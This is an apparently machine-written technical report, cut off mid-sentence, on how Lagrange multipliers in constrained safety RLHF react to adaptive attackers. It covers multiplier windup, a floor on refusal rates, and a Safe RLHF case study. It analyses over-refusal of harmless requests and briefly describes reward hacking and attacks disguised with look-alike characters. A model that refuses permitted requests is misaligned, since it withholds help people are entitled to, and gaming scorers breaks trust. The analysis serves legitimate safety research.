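# Lagrange multipliers in safety training of language models against an adaptive attacker

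## Background: training a model to be helpful under a limit on harm

Developers can train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers under a fixed limit. They enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight of harm relative to helpfulness in the training score. The multiplier automatically rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. Average harm depends on the prompts, and in safety training many of these come from an attacker, a person or another model whose prompts are meant to draw harmful answers out of the model being trained (the defender). The attacker adapts to the defender's behavior, so a new kind of attack can raise average harm, and therefore the multiplier, before the defender has changed. The higher weight then applies to every prompt, including harmless requests, and the defender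 may start refusing those too.

### Reward, cost and the KL penalty

The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this setting, the language model is called a policy, written π, because it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer.

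Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. Reward therefore has no natural zero.

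A separate cost model, c(x, y), scores harm, with higher values for more harmful answers. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the standard example of this kind of training, annotators ranked answers for harm separately from helpfulness and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The labels put zero cost at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Rankings alone would not fix the zero point for cost, just as they do not for reward, so a limit on average cost would have no fixed meaning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) assumes a more exact scale, on which σ(c(x, y)) is the probability that a human judge labels the answer unsafe, so a cost of zero means a 50% chance of that label.

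Both scorers approximate human judgement imperfectly, and a model trained hard against an imperfect scorer tends to find answers that score well without being good. The common safeguard is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and training subtracts from the objective β times the divergence between the defender and a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the defender as it was when reinforcement learning began. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, say the penalty preserves the quality of the language and prevents over-optimisation of the reward. Some recent RLHF work omits it, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, but the theory of constrained training relies on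 it.

### The constrained problem and the dual update

Write R(π) for the defender's mean reward minus the KL penalty, J(π) for its mean cost, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) subject to J(π) ≤ d

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the version from Dai and colleagues the standard constrained RLHF objective. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to stay under the harm threshold, then relaxed this to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter requirement. Under the relaxed limit, many answers with very low harm scores can offset a few that are very harmful. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same objection for reinforcement learning in general, arguing that a single multiplier pools risk over all situations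 and so does not guarantee safety in any one of them.

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(J(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multiplier λ that makes it as small as possible. For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so the defender's side of the problem is ordinary RLHF with the combined score r − λc. The best policy for that score has a closed form, which Chittepu and colleagues derive:

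π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β)

This policy is the reference model's probabilities, scaled up for reward and down for cost, then renormalised. Raising λ moves probability away from higher-cost answers on every prompt, and the policy's mean cost never rises.

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so training adjusts it as it goes. The defender answers a batch of prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and their average gives an estimate of J. The plain dual update then sets

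λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

where α is a step size and J − d is the violation. The reinforcement learning step uses the new λ in its combined score, and the cycle repeats. If the defender exceeds its cost budget, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the multiplier grows and unsafe behaviour draws a stronger penalty.

As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all violations so far. It therefore rises steadily while the violation is constant, rises more slowly if J falls but stays above the limit d, and starts to fall only once J is below d.

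In theory, the problem is concave and has a well-defined solution over the set of all possible policies. But a neural network can represent only some of those policies, and the objective is not concave in its weights. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, add that even in very simple min-max problems of this type, plain updates can rotate around the solution without converging to it. The standard guarantees then cover only the average over all training steps, but developers deploy the model from the last step.

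### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a developer loosens the limit d slightly. The best achievable R goes up, and the rate at which it goes up is λ*, the multiplier at the solution:

λ* = ∂R*/∂d

So λ* is how much helpfulness, net of the KL penalty, would increase per unit increase in the cost limit. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel derive this relation for optimisation problems in general in *Convex Optimization*, and *CLAUSE* (2025) states it for constrained reinforcement learning. Chittepu and colleagues call the multiplier a "shadow price for harmfulness". If the best policy stays under the limit anyway, loosening the limit doesn't increase helpfulness, and λ* is zero. If λ* is positive, the best policy is exactly at the limit, with J = d.

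λ is measured in reward points per cost point. Trained models set both scales, so λ values from runs with different scorers are hardly comparable. λ can also be interpreted as a price only at the solution. During training, it is a running sum of past violations, and after an abrupt change in the prompts it can be far from its value at the solution for the new prompts.

### Feasibility and blanket refusal

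Slater's condition holds when at least one policy has mean cost J strictly below the limit d. For a concave problem like this one, the condition guarantees that a finite multiplier λ* exists and that solving for the multiplier solves the original problem. If J exceeds d by at least some fixed amount under every policy, the plain dual update raises λ without bound.

A model that refuses everything will usually satisfy Slater's condition. Du and colleagues defend the assumption on roughly these grounds, citing a language model that declines harmful questions and becomes somewhat less helpful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which is harmless and completely useless. Such a policy ignores the prompt, so it should meet the limit whatever the attacker sends, which is a stronger property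 than Slater's condition for one fixed set of prompts. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024), on constrained reinforcement learning more broadly, measures feasibility under adversarial constraints by the margin a single policy can keep at every step, and blanket refusal is the obvious candidate for that policy.

A cost model scores the prompt together with the answer, so it may give even a refusal a fairly high cost when the prompt is vile enough. If a developer sets the limit d below the cost of refusals, either no answer can meet it or only an unusually bland one can.

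Refusal also puts a ceiling on the price. Let π₀ be the policy that always refuses and π* the best policy within the limit. Because π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, π₀ cannot do better there, and rearranging that inequality gives

λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π₀)) / (d − J(π₀))

The numerator is the helpfulness lost by refusing everything, and the denominator is the gap between the limit d and the harm score of a refusal. Du and colleagues use this ratio to bound the multiplier in their algorithm. As d falls towards the harm score of a refusal, the denominator shrinks and the bound becomes too large to restrict the multiplier much.

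### When the attacker changes the average

So far J has looked like a property of the defender. It is an average over prompts too, and in adversarial training the attacker chooses many of them. Let q_t be the distribution of training prompts at step t and C_t(x) the defender's mean cost on prompt x at that step. Then J_t is the average of C_t(x) over prompts drawn from q_t, and its change from one step to the next splits exactly into two sums:

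J_{t+1} − J_t = Σ_x [q_{t+1}(x) − q_t(x)] C_t(x) + Σ_x q_{t+1}(x) [C_{t+1}(x) − C_t(x)]

The first sum comes from the change in prompts and the second from the change in the defender, and the dual update uses only their total. If the defender does not change, the second sum is zero, but J can still change through the first.

The prompt distribution would matter less in plain RLHF with a KL penalty. Du and colleagues point out that the best unconstrained policy does not depend on that distribution, since the best answer to one prompt does not depend on how often another appears. In practice there is some influence, because a real network shares its weights across prompts. A limit on mean cost ties the prompts together even in theory, because a single λ applies to all of them and its right value depends on the mix. Attacks on one topic can therefore change the ideal answer to an unrelated question.

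An attacker can shift the mix in several ways, and it helps to write J out by type of prompt. Let p be the share of attacks among the training prompts and s the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer. Let h be the mean cost of those harmful answers, k the mean cost of the answers to failed attacks (mostly refusals), and b the mean cost on harmless requests. Then

J = p[s·h + (1 − s)·k] + (1 − p)·b

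When attacks become more common but don't otherwise change, p rises. J rises too if attacks have a higher average cost than harmless requests, as they normally do when the defender still fails often. If the defender already refuses nearly all attacks, more of them can lower J, because refusals may have a lower cost than ordinary answers.

The attacker finds prompts that succeed no more often but draw more severe answers, so h rises. A few extreme answers can raise the mean as much as many mild ones. The plain dual update is the same in both cases, although a developer might want to respond to them very differently.

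An attacker can hide harmful intent in an ordinary-looking request, which raises s because the defender no longer recognises the intent. This may raise J as much as the other shifts do, but to bring J down again, the defender now has to refuse prompts that closely resemble legitimate ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to cues in the harmful training prompts that benign requests can also contain. Better-disguised attacks share more of these cues with the benign requests they imitate.

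### Why refusal is the cheapest way to lower cost

If the defender can write an answer that is both safe and useful, that answer gets a higher combined score r − λc than a refusal. But the defender has to discover such answers during training, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Refusing can be easier to learn because a refusal is short and nearly the same for every prompt. An instruction-tuned model often gives refusals some probability already, so the KL penalty for using them more need not be large. A refusal also avoids harm when the defender cannot tell an attack from an honest question. Human feedback can favor refusals too. Bai and colleagues traced the evasiveness of an earlier assistant to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and they expected intensive training for harmlessness to produce a model that simply refuses to help.

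The multiplier decides how far this goes. Take one prompt and compare a full answer with a refusal, leaving the KL penalty aside. If the answer has the higher cost, the refusal has the better combined score once

λ > (r_answer − r_refusal) / (c_answer − c_refusal)

On a real attack, the gap in cost between answering and refusing is wide, so a modest λ is enough to favor refusal. On a benign prompt that resembles an attack, the cost model may give a good answer only a slightly higher cost than a refusal. The threshold is then high but finite, and a large enough λ will cross it. A prompt has no such threshold only if the answer costs no more than the refusal. Some over-refusal comes from refusal habits that spread beyond the prompts that taught them, as *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes. The inequality shows a separate cause. If λ is high enough, the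 training objective rewards refusing certain harmless requests, even when the defender can reliably tell them from attacks.

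## How a wave of new attacks raises the multiplier and the refusal rate: a worked example

This simplified example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how a wave of attacks leads to refusals of harmless requests. The defender either answers each prompt in full or refuses it. Refusing has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. Answering has a reward of 1, even when the prompt is an attack, because the reward model scores only helpfulness. Answering has a cost of 1 for an attack, 0.2 for a benign look-alike, and 0 for any other request. The cost limit d is 0.1.

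### Windup: a short attack and a long recovery

Suppose λ has settled at 1 and the step size α is 0.1. Attackers then find a new kind of prompt that the defender usually answers, and J stays at 0.5 for 50 steps. This is 0.4 above the limit of 0.1, so each step adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to λ, which rises from 1 to 3 over the 50 steps. The defender then learns to refuse the new attack, and J drops to 0.05. J is now only 0.05 below the limit, so each step subtracts 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 from λ. At that rate, λ takes 400 steps to return to 1, eight times as long as it took to rise.

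A smaller step size α lowers the peak of λ, but the recovery still lasts (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.1 − 0.05) = 8 times as long as the wave. Recovery is slower because the limit d is near the bottom of J's range in this model, so J can rise as much as 0.9 above d but fall only 0.1 below it. Even a defender that refused every prompt, which would bring J to its minimum of 0, would need 200 steps to bring λ back to 1.

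A stricter limit makes recovery from an overshoot slower. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) considers a control policy that must be safe with probability 99.9%. A policy that is never unsafe beats that requirement by only 0.001, so after an overshoot, the running sum used to compute the multiplier shrinks by 0.001 a step, and the policy stays too cautious for a long time. The multiplier can recover faster with a cost model that gives clearly safe answers negative scores, as Dai and colleagues' model does, because the average cost can fall further below the limit.

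This build-up is called windup, a term from control engineering. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) explains that *integrator windup* occurs when a controller's output reaches a physical limit and the feedback loop breaks. For example, if a valve is already fully open, the error persists and the controller keeps adding it up. Nothing limits λ in the model, but the loop is broken in a similar way because J doesn't respond to λ during the wave.

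*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control theory to describe the plain dual update as an integral controller, because the update sums past violations. λ therefore peaks just as a violation ends. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, cost and multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Du and colleagues' plot for a language model also shows λ rising while cost was over the limit and falling afterwards, but their run lasted only 20 steps and had no attacker.

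The figure of 400 steps is optimistic because it assumes that J stays at 0.05. As λ falls, the defender should refuse less, and J should rise back towards the limit. If J rises linearly from 0.05 at λ = 3 to 0.1 at λ = 1, λ falls more and more slowly and is still about 1.74 after 400 steps.

### From the multiplier to refusals

The closed-form policy for a fixed λ scales the reference model's probability of an answer with reward r and cost c by exp((r − λc)/β), and that of a refusal by 1. Dividing the refusal's probability by the answer's removes the normalising constant, and taking the logarithm gives

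log-odds of refusal = starting log-odds + (λc − r)/β

where the starting log-odds are those of the reference model. Each unit of λ therefore multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(c/β).

Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference model is equally likely to answer or refuse a benign look-alike, so the starting log-odds are zero. At λ = 1 the log-odds are (0.2 − 1)/0.5 = −1.6, and the defender refuses 17% of the time. It refuses 31% of the time at λ = 3 and 50% at λ = 5. The wave in the example almost doubles refusals of look-alikes, from 17% to 31%, although neither the look-alikes nor their scores have changed. λ passes through the same values as it rises and falls, but it falls eight times more slowly. If look-alikes arrive at a steady rate, eight ninths of the extra refusals therefore happen while λ is falling, after the defender has learned to refuse the attack.

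By comparison, when the defender recognises an attack, again with even starting odds, it refuses 50% of the time at λ = 1, 98% at λ = 3 and almost always at λ = 5. Raising λ from 3 to 5 therefore adds less than 2 percentage points to the refusal rate on such attacks and 19 to the rate on look-alikes. Chittepu and colleagues prove more generally that, as λ rises, mean cost falls at a rate equal to the variance in cost among the defender's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Once the defender refuses nearly every known attack, its answers to those attacks vary little in cost, so raising λ further does little for safety.

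A new attack starts with lower odds of refusal than a known one. Suppose it is disguised so well that the reference model refuses it only 0.1% of the time. At λ = 3, the defender refuses it about 5% of the time but already refuses 31% of look-alikes. J can therefore stay high through the whole wave while λ climbs. At λ = 5, the defender would refuse the new attack 75% of the time, so a high enough multiplier does eventually work, but only after the defender has started refusing many look-alikes.

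β matters too. With β = 0.1 in place of 0.5, refusals of look-alikes are negligible at λ = 1, about 2% at λ = 3, 50% at λ = 5 and 88% at λ = 6. A weak KL penalty thus hides the problem until λ gets close to r/c, here 5, and then refusals rise abruptly.

All of this depends on look-alikes having a positive cost, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested the cost model from Safe RLHF, which gives positive scores to answers it classes as unsafe. Asked for help with a lock-picking scene in a book, the assistant answered that the character would need a lockpick or a locksmith, and the cost model scored that answer 0.80. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal of a request about breaking into government databases. They attribute these scores to the ranking data. With k answers to a prompt there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k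 safe-or-unsafe labels, so a safe answer that loses to safer ones can get an unsafe score. They also find that the model reacts to words such as "dangerous" regardless of context. They were promoting a rival cost model, and two examples don't establish how common the errors are, but the mechanism is plausible.

In the closest experimental analogue, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025, *Honesty over Accuracy*) trained a small language model to admit ignorance on logic puzzles. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. The probability of error corresponds to c here, and abstaining corresponds to refusal. With λ between 1 and 5, the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. At λ = 20 it abstained on everything. These results support the link from λ to abstention, but they don't test windup because the penalty was fixed within each run.

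### The refusal floor

So far the defender could eventually tell the new attacks apart from everything else. Suppose instead that attackers disguise their prompts so well that the defender cannot distinguish them from benign look-alikes, and must refuse both at the same rate ρ. Let q be the share of all training prompts that are such attacks. The ones it answers contribute q(1 − ρ) to mean cost, and this alone must not exceed d. Hence

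ρ ≥ 1 − d/q

With d = 0.1, the defender must refuse at least 50% of both groups when q = 0.2, and at least 75% when q = 0.4. Below q = 0.1, the inequality requires no refusals. The inequality follows from the limit, so it holds for every policy that meets the limit, however the developer updates λ.

If the defender can tell attacks from look-alikes, the same inequality applies only to attacks, and the defender doesn't have to refuse look-alikes. It still refuses some, because answering them has a positive cost and the same λ applies to both groups. The table gives the resting value of λ, where J equals 0.1, assuming β = 0.5, even starting odds, and attacks and look-alikes that are equally common. If the defender can't tell the two groups apart, answering either has an average cost of 0.6.

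| Share of prompts in each group | Can the defender tell them apart? | Resting λ | Refusal rate on attacks | Refusal rate on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 1.34 | 66% | 19% |
| 20% | No | 1.95 | 58% | 58% |
| 40% | Yes | 2.11 | 90% | 24% |
| 40% | No | 2.78 | 79% | 79% |

The rates in the inseparable rows are a little above the floors of 50% and 75%, because answered look-alikes also add to J. When the groups are at 20% each, a defender that can no longer tell them apart refuses three times as many look-alikes as before and still answers more attacks.

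How often real attacks are inseparable from harmless requests seems to vary by model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced the letters of harmful and harmless requests with similar-looking characters and wrapped them in a typical attack template. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones on the same themes. With the disguise, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5-7B preserved much of the difference, refusing 91% of disguised harmful requests and 30% of disguised harmless ones. The models could mostly read the altered text, so the information was available to them. Llama's result also depended on the type of disguise. With mathematical bold letters, it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. These tests used finished models and 100 prompts per condition, and they don't show what further training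 could achieve.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, come closer to that. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on attacks paired with its own safe answers, and attack success on one benchmark fell from 11.5% to 2–3%. Refusals of benign prompts written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. When they mixed in an equal number of such benign prompts with helpful answers, those refusals fell to 30–51%, while attack success rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. The experiment had no multiplier. It shows that the defender could learn part of the distinction between attacks and benign prompts once training contained examples of both, so high refusal rates after training on attacks alone do not prove that there is a floor.

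*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Across 21 models it found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. If inseparable attacks dominated, models that comply with fewer harmful prompts should refuse more harmless ones, though differences in the models' size and training data could hide such a trade-off. Some attacks may still be very hard to screen out in theory. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the proof concerns external filters, and the defender itself might still recognise those prompts.

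A developer can lower the floor by loosening the limit or by putting fewer attacks into the training mix. Because q is the share of attacks among training prompts, doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the floor from 50% to 75% even if real users send hardly any attacks.

A third option, giving a partial answer, would also help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares training a model to refuse with training it to give the most useful answer that is still safe. On prompts of unclear intent, the second approach was safer, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. In the worked example, if a partial answer to an attack causes harm h instead of 1, the floor on the refusal rate becomes 1 − d/(qh). At q = 0.2, the floor disappears when h is 0.5 or less.

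### The next wave

An adaptive attacker keeps looking for new attacks after the first wave. At λ = 3 the defender refuses 98% of the known attacks, so repeating them gains the attacker almost nothing, while a new disguise still succeeds about 95% of the time. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) rewarded an attacker model for drawing toxic answers, periodically fine-tuned the defender to refuse the prompts it had found, and then restarted the attacker from its original weights. Old attacks no longer earned reward, so the attacker had to find others. Attackers trained this way succeeded 31% of the time against defenders hardened by an earlier method, while that method's attackers succeeded 0.07% of the time against defenders hardened by Active Attacks.

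Now suppose each new wave begins after only 200 quiet steps instead of 400. λ has fallen only from 3 to 2 when the second wave begins, still well above its resting value, and that wave raises it to 4. The third raises it to 5. The model refuses 31%, 40% and 50% of look-alikes at the three peaks, although no wave was worse than the first. With these numbers, λ rises overall unless at least eight steps in nine are quiet.

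In the model, λ cannot climb forever, because a higher λ makes the defender refuse more, which lowers J both during waves and between them. While λ is positive, it tracks the sum of past violations, so a bounded λ means that the average violation shrinks towards zero over a long run. The plain dual update therefore meets the limit on average, but it does so by offsetting harmful answers during waves with extra caution in the quiet periods, which does not undo the harm from those answers.

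Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, object to this kind of accounting in general, because a self-driving car does not repair one crash by avoiding the next. They count only the positive violations. They also restate a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that, when an adversary chooses the constraints, no algorithm can guarantee that both its average violation and its average loss of reward shrink to zero, where the loss is measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight that meets the constraints on average. Stradi and colleagues' own algorithms do well if the total drift in rewards and costs is small, but the guarantee weakens as the drift grows. An attacker who keeps inventing new prompts causes such drift. The impossibility result concerns much simpler systems than language models, but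 it suggests that a better update rule won't fully solve the problem. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, state a corresponding restriction on their guarantee for RLHF, which covers an average over a fixed distribution of prompts and does not extend to a change in that distribution.

### Transient and permanent over-refusal

Windup and the floor both cause refusals of harmless requests, but they call for different responses. When windup is the cause, J is below the limit and λ is falling, so refusals decline without intervention if no new wave arrives. Refusals caused by the floor occur with J at the limit and λ steady, and they persist until the prompts, the limit or the defender's ability to distinguish attacks changes. The defender's refusals of 17% of look-alikes at λ = 1 also persist, but they result from the cost model's scores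 rather than an inability to tell prompts apart.

Damping or capping the multiplier can reduce the transient part, but neither lowers the floor. A cap below the resting value means the limit is violated. In the last row of the table, for example, a cap of 2 would leave J at about 0.19.

One of the runs by Mohamadi and colleagues showed both temporary and sustained abstention. With the penalty fixed at 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, while on hard puzzles it stayed above 95%. The spike cannot be windup, since λ never changed. The model first learned to abstain on almost all puzzles, then learned which were worth the risk of answering. A developer who sees a burst of refusals should therefore check whether λ rose beforehand. If it didn't, changing the dual update may not help.

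### What the model leaves out

The refusal formula assumes that the defender adjusts fully to each new λ, but Stooke and colleagues note that training only partly optimises the policy at each step. Refusals can then keep rising after λ has begun to fall, and J stays above the limit for longer, which adds to the windup. Late measurements have a similar effect. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that multiplier updates can lag behind policy changes when cost estimates are delayed.

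The model also treats J as known, whereas training estimates it from a batch. This probably matters less at the step size used here. If every answer is scored 0 or 1 for cost and a batch has 64 prompts, sampling error moves λ by only about 0.05 over the 400-step recovery, while λ falls by 2. Larger step sizes are riskier. When Stooke and colleagues raised the step size from 0.001 to 0.1, the multiplier swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Systematic errors in the cost model, unlike sampling error, don't average out at any step size.

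The most serious omission is generalisation between prompts. In the model, λ has no effect on a request with zero cost. But a real network shares weights across prompts, so what the defender learns from attacks can affect how it responds to other requests. When Gupta and colleagues trained on attacks alone, refusals of plain benign prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%, whereas the same amount of training on ordinary prompts left the rate at 4.7%. Adding benign prompts that look like jailbreaks to the attack training reduced the refusal rate to 14–17%, still about three times the original rate.

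## Safe RLHF: three rounds of training with human red-teaming in between

Safe RLHF dates from October 2023 and its 7-billion-parameter models are small and old by current standards, but it is still the closest early case of a multiplier being used against a changing set of attacks. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, trained a chat model in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they tried to break the latest version by hand (human red-teaming) and added successful prompts to the training set. The prompts stayed the same within each round, and λ was reset for each one. Unlike in the worked example, no new attacks were added in the middle of a run.

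### The pipeline and what changed between rounds

Training began from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-answer pairs. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers to every prompt. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime, and then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harm. The team trained the reward and cost models on these judgements, then fine-tuned the chat model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

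Annotation took about two weeks per round and quality control another week, while training took 10 to 20 hours. The human attackers therefore worked against a fixed model, which was then trained against a fixed set of attacks.

The table gives the main settings. The percentages in its first four rows are calculated from the prompt and answer counts that Dai and colleagues published. A "solved" prompt is a safety-related prompt that the current model already handled, and an "unsolved" one still drew harmful answers.

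| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 (9%) | 636 (11%) |
| Unsolved safety prompts | 3,491 (66%) | 1,500 (31%) | 942 (17%) |
| Solved safety prompts | 379 (7%) | 1,449 (30%) | 2,471 (45%) |
| Unsafe answers in the preference data | 51% | 30% | 11% |
| Cost limit d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

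The remaining prompts, between a quarter and a third in every round, had nothing to do with safety.

Unsolved and red-team prompts together fell from 66% of the mix to 40% and then to 28%, because in each round of training the model solved more old prompts than the red team added. Red-teaming therefore did not make the overall mix harder for the defender. Dai and colleagues say they began red-teaming partly to keep the mix balanced as unsolved prompts became scarcer.

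The tighter limit may have been a bigger shock to the multiplier than the attacks. Lowering d from 0 to −3 raises the violation by 3, as much as a rise of 3 in mean cost would. In the team's evaluation plots, answers have costs between about −10 and 10. Even if every red-team prompt in round two had an answer at the top of that range and replaced a prompt with an answer at the bottom, mean cost would have risen by only 0.095 × 20 = 1.9. But round two may not have opened with a large violation. The scale of the plot for round one extends down to −6, so Beaver-v1 may already have averaged less than −3 on the old prompts and the old cost model.

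Many parts of the training setup changed at once between rounds, so comparing the rounds can't isolate the effect of any one change. Between rounds one and two, the prompts, reward model, cost model, reference model, limit, and the multiplier's starting value and step size all changed.

### Where the zero point comes from

Dai and colleagues fix the zero of the cost scale by adding the safety labels to the usual ranking loss. For a pair of answers in which y_w is the more harmful and y_l the less harmful, the cost model minimises

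−log σ(c(y_w) − c(y_l)) − log σ(s_w·c(y_w)) − log σ(s_l·c(y_l))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term puts the more harmful answer higher. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. This amounts to imagining an extra answer exactly on the boundary, with a cost of zero, and treating each label as the result of a comparison with it.

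The safety labels are essential. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the round-one rankings alone, it ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly, but the sign of its score matched the safety label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. The scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Training with the labels as well raised ranking accuracy to 74.47% and sign accuracy to 95.62%.

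On the exact scale that Du and colleagues assume, an answer with a cost of −3 would have about a 5% chance of being labelled unsafe. Limiting the average cost to −3 is a much weaker guarantee. If 90% of answers cost −4 and 10% cost 6, the average is still −3, but the answers that cost 6 are almost certainly harmful.

### Results

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the team's evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4 and human judges compare the models' answers in pairs, and converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess. With human judges, Beaver-v3 rated 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. With GPT-4, it rated 245 points higher for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness. By the standard Elo formula, the human ratings correspond to Beaver-v3 winning about 89%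 of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

These large gains on both measures are good evidence that constrained training can work over several rounds, but weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker. The evaluation set contained prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the red-team prompts from each phase. The team had found those red-team prompts by attacking Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. Someone attacking Beaver-v3 would search for new prompts that worked against it, and 2.45% is not an estimate of that attacker's success rate.

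The appendix also prints five successful attacks with Beaver-v3's later answers, which suggest what the defender learned from red-teaming. All five answers decline the request. Some of these refusals are plainly right, such as declining to write a program that uses race to judge whether someone is a good official. Another attack was a request for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 listed some, but Beaver-v3 answered that it could not explain them because such restrictions violate the principles of equitable education. A student preparing for a debate might reasonably ask the same question. Five examples chosen to illustrate attacks can't show how often Beaver-v3 refuses reasonable questions, but they fit the expectation that refusal is the easiest behavior to learn.

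The training procedure may also hide instability. Dai and colleagues compared models from different steps of a run and chose one that had trained enough but had not yet started to exploit errors in the reward and cost models. They did the same for the competing methods, which makes the comparisons fairer. But if λ spiked late in a run and the model began refusing too much, they could have chosen an earlier model, and the results would not show the problem.

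### The comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested whether an adjustable multiplier was useful by training models on r − νc with seven fixed weights ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 produced more balanced models, but these still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

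This favours adjustment, but not decisively. For a given set of prompts, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier at the solution, λ*, has the same best policy as the constrained problem, so adjustment does not make a better policy possible. Its advantage may have arisen because the best fixed weight lay between the ones tested, for example between 2 and 5. Changing the weight during training might also lead the model along a better path. The two methods may also have used different scales. As the paper describes them, the fixed-weight runs did not divide the combined score by 1 + ν, whereas Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ. At ν = 100 the KL penalty was therefore far weaker relative to the score, which could explain some of the poor results at high weights. A fixed-weight run with ν set to Safe RLHF's final λ, and with the same division, would have separated these explanations.

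Dai and colleagues published a curve of the multiplier λ for the first round only. It covers about 300 steps and plots λ on a scale from 0 to 6, alongside a moving average of cost on a scale from −6 to 2. They use it to show that λ falls once the model meets the cost limit, which avoids needless pressure to reduce harm. They also say that round three mostly maintained the safety already reached, and they credit the adjustable multiplier for this. That may be right, but without curves for rounds two and three, readers can't check how λ changed after either round of red-teaming.

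### An update that accelerates

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library for safe reinforcement learning that several of the same researchers helped to write, gives the plain dual update. Safe RLHF uses a different rule. Writing V for the violation J − d, it is

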